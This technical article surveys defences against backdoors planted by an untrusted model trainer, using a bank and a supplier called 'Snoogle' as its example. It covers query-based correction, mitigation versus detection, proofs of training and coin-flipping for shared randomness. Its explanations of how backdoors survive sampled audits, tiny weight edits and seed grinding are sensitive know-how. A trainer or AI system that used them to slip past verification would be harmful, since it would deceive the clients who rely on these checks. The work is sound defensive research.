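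The method has to extrapolate, which magnifies errors. Suppose the correct outputs at distances 0.9 and 0.8 from x* are 4.8 and 4.6. The straight line through them gives 3 at x*. If the model outputs 4.61 instead of 4.6, the estimate becomes 3.09, so an error of 0.01 grows ninefold. In n dimensions, nearly all the volume is close to the edge, so the two points are usually close together and errors grow by a factor of roughly n.

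The theorem guarantees an answer within δ of the right linear function if the model is within δ/(20n) of that function on at least 99% of inputs, where n is the number of coordinates. The data's labels must be equally close to the function. With 1,000 coordinates and δ = 0.1, the model must be accurate to five millionths. The defence needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n. But fitting a new linear function takes only about n labelled examples, so a bank with several thousand loan records could train its own model instead of using the supplier's.

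A dishonest trainer can still choose where the answer falls within the range of ±δ. The paper proposes limiting this influence by adding a random offset to the answer, then rounding it down to a multiple of βδ, for some number β. The trainer can then change the distribution of the rounded answer by at most about 1/β. With β = 20, that limit is about 5%, but the error can grow to 21δ.

A second version prevents the trainer from pushing the answer up or down on average. It assumes that label noise is random rather than malicious, and it uses some labelled examples to measure and subtract any systematic bias in the model. With n coordinates, errors then grow by a factor of about n^0.9 instead of n, which is only a twofold improvement for 1,000 coordinates, ignoring constants.

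The potential savings are much larger for polynomials. A polynomial of degree 3 in 1,000 variables has about 168 million coefficients, so learning it from scratch takes an enormous number of examples. The defence needs only four queries per repetition and no examples. But the proof only guarantees that errors grow by at most a factor of 4·(80nk²)ᵏ for degree k and n variables, which is about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ here. The supplied model would therefore need more precision than the roughly 16 significant digits of ordinary 64-bit numbers.

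Some growth of this kind is unavoidable if the defender wants the true value at x* and can only query the model. The degree-4 polynomial (1 − ‖x‖²)² equals 1 at the centre of the unit ball. In 1,000 dimensions, it is below two millionths on about half of the ball, because most points are close to the edge. A model that always answers 0 is therefore extremely accurate whether the true function is this polynomial or zero, and querying it can't reveal whether the true value at the centre is 1 or 0.

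### Tasks without known structure

All these methods depend on knowing what kind of function gives the right answers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that some such assumption is necessary. If the labels are completely random, the answer to one query gives no information about any other input. Queries then help a defender no more than the same number of labelled examples would, up to a constant factor, so cleaning a model is about as hard as learning from scratch. An earlier theorem by Vitaly Feldman implies a similar limit for any method that has to work for every distribution of inputs.

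Image and language tasks have some structure, but nobody has shown that it is the kind random self-reduction requires. To correct a classifier's answer for a photograph of a boot, a defender would need to turn the photograph into several others. Each would have to look like a random draw from the data, and their correct labels together would have to determine the original's label. Adding two photographs pixel by pixel doesn't achieve this. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way.

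The conditions on the inputs are also unrealistic. The proofs assume independent random bits or points spread evenly over a known region, whereas a loan applicant's age and income are related. A 2023 method by Arora and colleagues corrects polynomials without knowing how the inputs are distributed, but it assumes the supplied model is nearly right on every input, which rules out a backdoor.

The 2024 paper contains proofs but no experiments, and it describes itself as preliminary evidence. It suggests looking for broader families of suitable tasks, and for methods that use the model's weights as well as its answers. Alam and Saalmann ask whether defenders could combine smoothing with the oblivious defence. For tasks where neither defence works, a bank could require proof that the supplier trained the model honestly.

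### When mitigation is easier than detection

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, ask whether defenders can mitigate attacks that they can't detect. Their defender trains a model honestly and publishes it, and an attacker who has seen the model sends an input. To defend by detection, the defender must flag the input if the model gets it wrong. To defend by mitigation, the defender must either flag the input or answer correctly, and this answer may differ from the model's. Both defences must leave ordinary inputs unflagged with high probability.

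For classification, a defence that detects bad inputs provably exists exactly when one that mitigates them does. A defender who can detect bad inputs can mitigate by using the model's own answer whenever the input isn't flagged. A defender who can mitigate can detect by flagging any input where the corrected answer differs from the model's. This works because each input has only one right label, so if the corrected answer is right, a model that disagrees with it must be wrong.

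This reasoning fails for generative tasks, where two models can give different but equally good answers to the same question, so a difference doesn't show that either is wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser construct an artificial generative task where mitigation is possible but detection isn't. Each question has a difficulty level, and a valid answer to a question at level k is a question at level k + √k or higher. A model trained on K examples can answer questions only up to about level K.

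The attacker starts with an easy question and feeds each of the model's answers back as the next question, until the questions reach a level the model can't handle. If K is a million, this takes about 2,000 rounds. Half of all natural questions are encrypted, which hides their level but still lets the model compute an answer. The attacker works with encrypted questions, so the final one looks like any other.

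Under three cryptographic assumptions, no efficient detector can reliably recognise this question, even with far more examples than the trainer used. A mitigator needs only about √K fresh examples, or roughly a thousand here, because the question is only slightly too hard for the model. These examples help because the attacker had to choose the question before the mitigator used them. The later paper with Struss, discussed in the previous section, proves a similar result for computing time instead of examples.

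These results assume an honest trainer, and Gluch and Goldwasser warn that the equivalence for classification may not hold when the trainer plants a backdoor. One direction still seems to hold, because if the oblivious defence gives the bank a reliable answer for an application, the bank can compare it with the model's answer and flag any difference. This doesn't contradict the proofs of undetectability, which concern inspectors who don't have a doctored input. But an ordinary mistake could also cause a flag, so a single flag wouldn't prove that Snoogle had planted a backdoor.

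## Proving that training and its randomness were honest

The bank can check how Snoogle made the model instead of inspecting the finished model or correcting its answers. If Snoogle has to prove that the delivered model is exactly what the agreed program produces from the agreed data, it can't attach a signature verifier afterwards. Goldwasser and colleagues call this verifiable delegation of learning. They warn that it doesn't stop their own lattice backdoor unless the check also covers the random numbers used in training.

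### Proving that a model is accurate

An interactive proof lets a weak verifier check the work of a powerful prover it doesn't trust. The verifier asks random questions, and a prover with a false claim will almost certainly get one wrong. Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff applied this idea to learning in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021). In their protocols, the prover convinces the verifier that a model is nearly as accurate as the best one in a given class. A bank can't learn this just by testing its classifier, because a score of 80% doesn't show whether another one in the class would reach 95%.

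Verifying sometimes takes much less data than learning. For functions made of a few parities, the prover queries the function on inputs of its choice, while the verifier needs only random labelled examples. For another class of functions, verifying takes nearly as many examples as learning.

A backdoored model would pass such a check, because it is as accurate as a clean one. It would also pass the newer check for language models in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The trainer commits to a model, an auditor then picks test texts, and the trainer proves how well the model scores on them. The proof doesn't cover how the trainer arrived at the weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations takes 131 seconds and checking them takes less than half a second.

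### Proving the training run

In a proof of training, the trainer first publishes commitments to the data and the starting weights. A commitment is a short value, such as a hash, that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. The trainer then proves that the agreed program turns those inputs into the delivered model. Many systems use zero-knowledge proofs, which keep the data and weights secret.

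Training consists largely of multiplying matrices, and checking a product takes much less computation than calculating it. In a method Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s, the verifier checks whether AB = C by picking a random vector r and comparing A(Br) with Cr. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the prover gives C as (19, 22) and (43, 50). With r = (2, 1), A(Br) and Cr both equal (60, 136). If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, Cr would be (60, 137). For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the check takes about 50 million multiplications, while calculating the product takes 69 billion.

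Producing the proof takes far longer than checking it. In Liang and colleagues' comparison, Kaizen, a 2024 system, takes 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters, and the proof takes 0.13 seconds to check. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take 102 days.

Newer systems handle larger models but prove only fine-tuning. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving each step this way takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. It lists *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) at 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, and checking takes less than 0.2 seconds.

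Checking only a sample of the work takes much less computation. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a fingerprint of the weights at every update and replay about 1% of the updates. This slowed training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19%. If each update has a 1% chance of being replayed, replay has a 99% chance of catching a trainer who falsifies 459 updates, but only a 1% chance of catching one who falsifies a single update, which is enough to plant a backdoor by editing weights. In their tests of tampered data, Liu and Sharma spread the changes evenly over the run, which makes them easier to catch.

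Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a similar design for the largest models. They estimate that it would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, and that a working prototype is about three years away. Their auditor checks 4,605 random entries in a table of results. This almost always catches a change to 1% of the entries, but catches a change to one entry in a million only about 0.5% of the time. Sampling is therefore better for checking how much computing a run used than for ruling out a small, targeted edit.

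### Why a valid proof can cover a tampered run

Even a complete proof of training may show only that the agreed program, given some set of random numbers, produces the delivered model. The lattice backdoor passes this test because an honest Gaussian draw could in principle produce any table of numbers, including Snoogle's patterned one.

Committing to the starting weights before training, as in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design, stops the trainer from changing them later but doesn't show how the trainer chose them. Liu and Sharma's verifier holds the full starting weights, but a bank can't detect a pattern in the first layer even when it has those weights.

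Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies: the client supplies the random numbers, the trainer proves that it sampled them properly, or several parties generate them together.

### Random numbers from the client

The bank can draw the first layer itself and send it to Snoogle with the data. For the network with 64 inputs and 1,200 features described earlier, the layer is 76,800 numbers. For a layer that turns a 224 × 224 colour image into 768 numbers, it is about 116 million, or roughly 460 megabytes. The bank could instead send a 256-bit seed, which both sides expand with the same public generator. But a pseudorandom generator's usual guarantee holds only against people who don't know the seed, and Snoogle knows it. The bank therefore has to assume that the generator's output has no useful pattern even for someone with the seed, as cryptographers often assume of good hash functions.

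When the model arrives, the bank compares its first layer with the one it ordered. Training never changes that layer, so the bank needs no cryptographic proof. This comparison prevents the random-layer backdoors, which are the hardest to find by inspection.

But everyone else has to trust the bank. A dishonest bank could plant a backdoor and possibly blame Snoogle for it. A public source of randomness avoids this problem. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) takes training seeds from the latest block of a blockchain, which everyone can look up and nobody is supposed to be able to predict.

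### Random numbers with a proof of origin

If the trainer draws the random numbers, it has to prove where they came from, because no efficient test of the numbers can rule out the lattice backdoor. One option is to require that they come from a short seed. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) compute the seed by hashing the training data and a 32-bit number that the trainer picks. A verifier with the data can recompute the starting weights and the order of the examples.

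The 32-bit number lets honest trainers run several experiments, but it also lets a dishonest one try about four billion seeds and keep the most useful. This technique, called grinding, wouldn't produce a lattice backdoor, because a random layer has practically no chance of matching a given key. A trainer who supplies the data could get more seeds by altering the data slightly, but couldn't feasibly try enough of them to find a match.

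Grinding is a bigger problem when a cheater's preferred outcome is fairly common. *VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) addresses it in private training, where the trainer must add Gaussian noise to each update and might prefer unusually small noise. The protocol first generates an unbiased seed. The trainer then proves that it converted uniform random numbers u and v into Gaussian ones using a standard formula, √(−2 ln u)·cos(2πv). Checking a proof takes 2 to 5 milliseconds. The same technique could verify that a network's starting weights were sampled correctly.

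The choice of random number generator also matters. The Mersenne Twister, which is common in scientific software, has a large internal state, and anyone who can set that state freely can dictate its next 624 outputs. A proof that the numbers came from this generator would be of little use unless it also showed that the trainer started from a short seed.

### Flipping coins together

Manuel Blum showed in 1981 how two people who don't trust each other can flip a coin by telephone. The bank and Snoogle can use the same idea to choose a seed:

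1. Snoogle picks a random 256-bit string a and sends the bank its hash.
2. The bank picks a random 256-bit string b and sends it to Snoogle.
3. Snoogle reveals a, and the bank checks that its hash matches.
4. Both compute the seed, which has a 1 wherever a and b differ and a 0 wherever they agree.

With four bits, a = 1011 and b = 0110 give 1101. Snoogle can't switch to another a after seeing b, because it would need to find two strings with the same hash. The bank can't tailor b to a, because it can't reverse the hash. If either side picks its string at random, every seed is equally likely. (To flip a single coin this way, Snoogle would have to add random padding before hashing, or the bank could simply hash 0 and 1 and see which matched.)

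Snoogle learns the seed first and could refuse to reveal *a* if it dislikes the result. If the seed were a single coin flip, allowing one restart would raise Snoogle's chance of getting the side it wants from 50% to 75%. With a 256-bit seed, restarting is another form of grinding, which doesn't help it plant a lattice backdoor.

A regulator or several independent servers can also contribute to the seed. Everyone commits to a string before anyone reveals theirs, and one honest participant is enough to make the seed random. Each participant should include their name in what they hash. Otherwise, a cheat could copy someone else's commitment and later their revealed string, and the two identical strings would cancel out.

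The parties also need to fix the program and the data before they flip the coins. If Snoogle could change the program afterwards, it could choose a preprocessing step that turns the known random layer into a patterned one.

### Which check stops which backdoor

The table compares two cases. In the first, the trainer gives a complete proof of training but picks the random numbers. In the second, the random numbers are trusted but there is no proof of training. In both cases, the client has prescribed an ordinary training program.

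| Backdoor | Where the secret enters | Proof of training only | Trusted random numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature verifier | Edit after training | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Random Fourier features, random ReLU layer | First layer | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Statistically undetectable | First layer | Not stopped | Stopped if collisions are hard to find |
| Hidden direction in a pre-trained classifier | Edit after training | Stopped | Not stopped |
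| Obfuscated trigger | Edit before obfuscation | Stopped if the proof covers obfuscation | Not stopped |
| Poisoned labels | Training data | Not stopped | Not stopped |

For random Fourier features, an honest first layer with enough features almost certainly has no key. With the statistically undetectable backdoor, honest matrices also have keys by chance, but if the random numbers are trusted, Snoogle would have to search for one like any outsider, which is infeasible if the lattice assumption holds. This check also rules out the honest use that Bogdanov and colleagues propose, in which a trainer plants a key to prove authorship, because the trainer has to choose the matrix to fit the key.

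If the agreed program adds random noise to the finished weights, as in the clean reference model for Sparse Backdoor, the pre-trained classifier needs both checks. Otherwise, Snoogle could pass off its patterned change as that noise.

For the obfuscated trigger, the proof has to cover every step from the data to the delivered network. The obfuscator's random numbers don't matter, since they can't change the circuit's outputs. With a zero-knowledge proof, Snoogle wouldn't have to show an auditor the original circuit, but current systems are far from being able to prove such an enormous computation.

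### Hardware that doesn't repeat itself

Replaying a training run is a reliable check only if the same inputs always give the same weights. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions affects the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, point out that two types of GPU can produce different weights from the same seed and data order. They get matching results by computing at higher precision, rounding, and recording the rounding direction in close cases. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead force the hardware to add in a fixed order, which slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6% to 8.2%.

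A verifier can also accept small differences. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, construct interactive proofs in which both sides round their numbers. The verifier accepts any result very close to the exact one and almost always rejects results that differ from it by more than a second, larger threshold. The work is theoretical, and a dishonest trainer could still make changes too small for the verifier to reject. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their checks would miss small changes to the weights, which could be enough to insert a backdoor.

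The lattice backdoor requires only tiny changes to the weights, because its layers are so closely spaced that an honest weight vector is never far from one. With a key of 1,000 equal-sized coordinates, Snoogle could move any vector onto a layer by changing each corresponding weight by at most about 0.00025, while a typical weight has size 1. The bank should therefore compare the network's first layer bit for bit. This is practical because generating that layer takes far less computation than training, so both sides can agree on exact arithmetic for it.

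### Untrusted data and borrowed expertise

A proof of training ties a model to its data but doesn't show that the data are sound. If Snoogle collects the loan records, it can poison them and then train honestly. Similarly, a proof of fine-tuning doesn't rule out a backdoor carried over from the original model. Choi and colleagues say that their method can't detect small amounts of undeclared data, so it could miss poisoned examples that Snoogle never reported.

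Goldwasser and colleagues consider the client's lack of expertise a more serious difficulty than cost. Their remedies work when the client knows which algorithm it wants and lacks only the computing power to run it. A client who hires Snoogle for its knowledge can't specify the algorithm. Snoogle may also refuse to disclose it, since training procedures are often trade secrets. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training normally reveal the procedure.

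Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design keeps the training procedure private by publishing only its hash. The bank would know that Snoogle followed a fixed procedure, but not whether that procedure was harmless. The proof would still be valid if the procedure's last step attached a signature verifier. An independent auditor could read the procedure in confidence, but would have to question every unexplained constant in it, as with the points in Dual EC.

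The loan classifier is one of the easier cases. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, is a standard and effective method for tables of records like the bank's. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) gives the first zero-knowledge proof of training for XGBoost. Two of its five authors work at J.P. Morgan. A bank could prescribe XGBoost without much expertise and supply its own records. XGBoost can also run without random choices, which would leave Snoogle no random numbers to tamper with.
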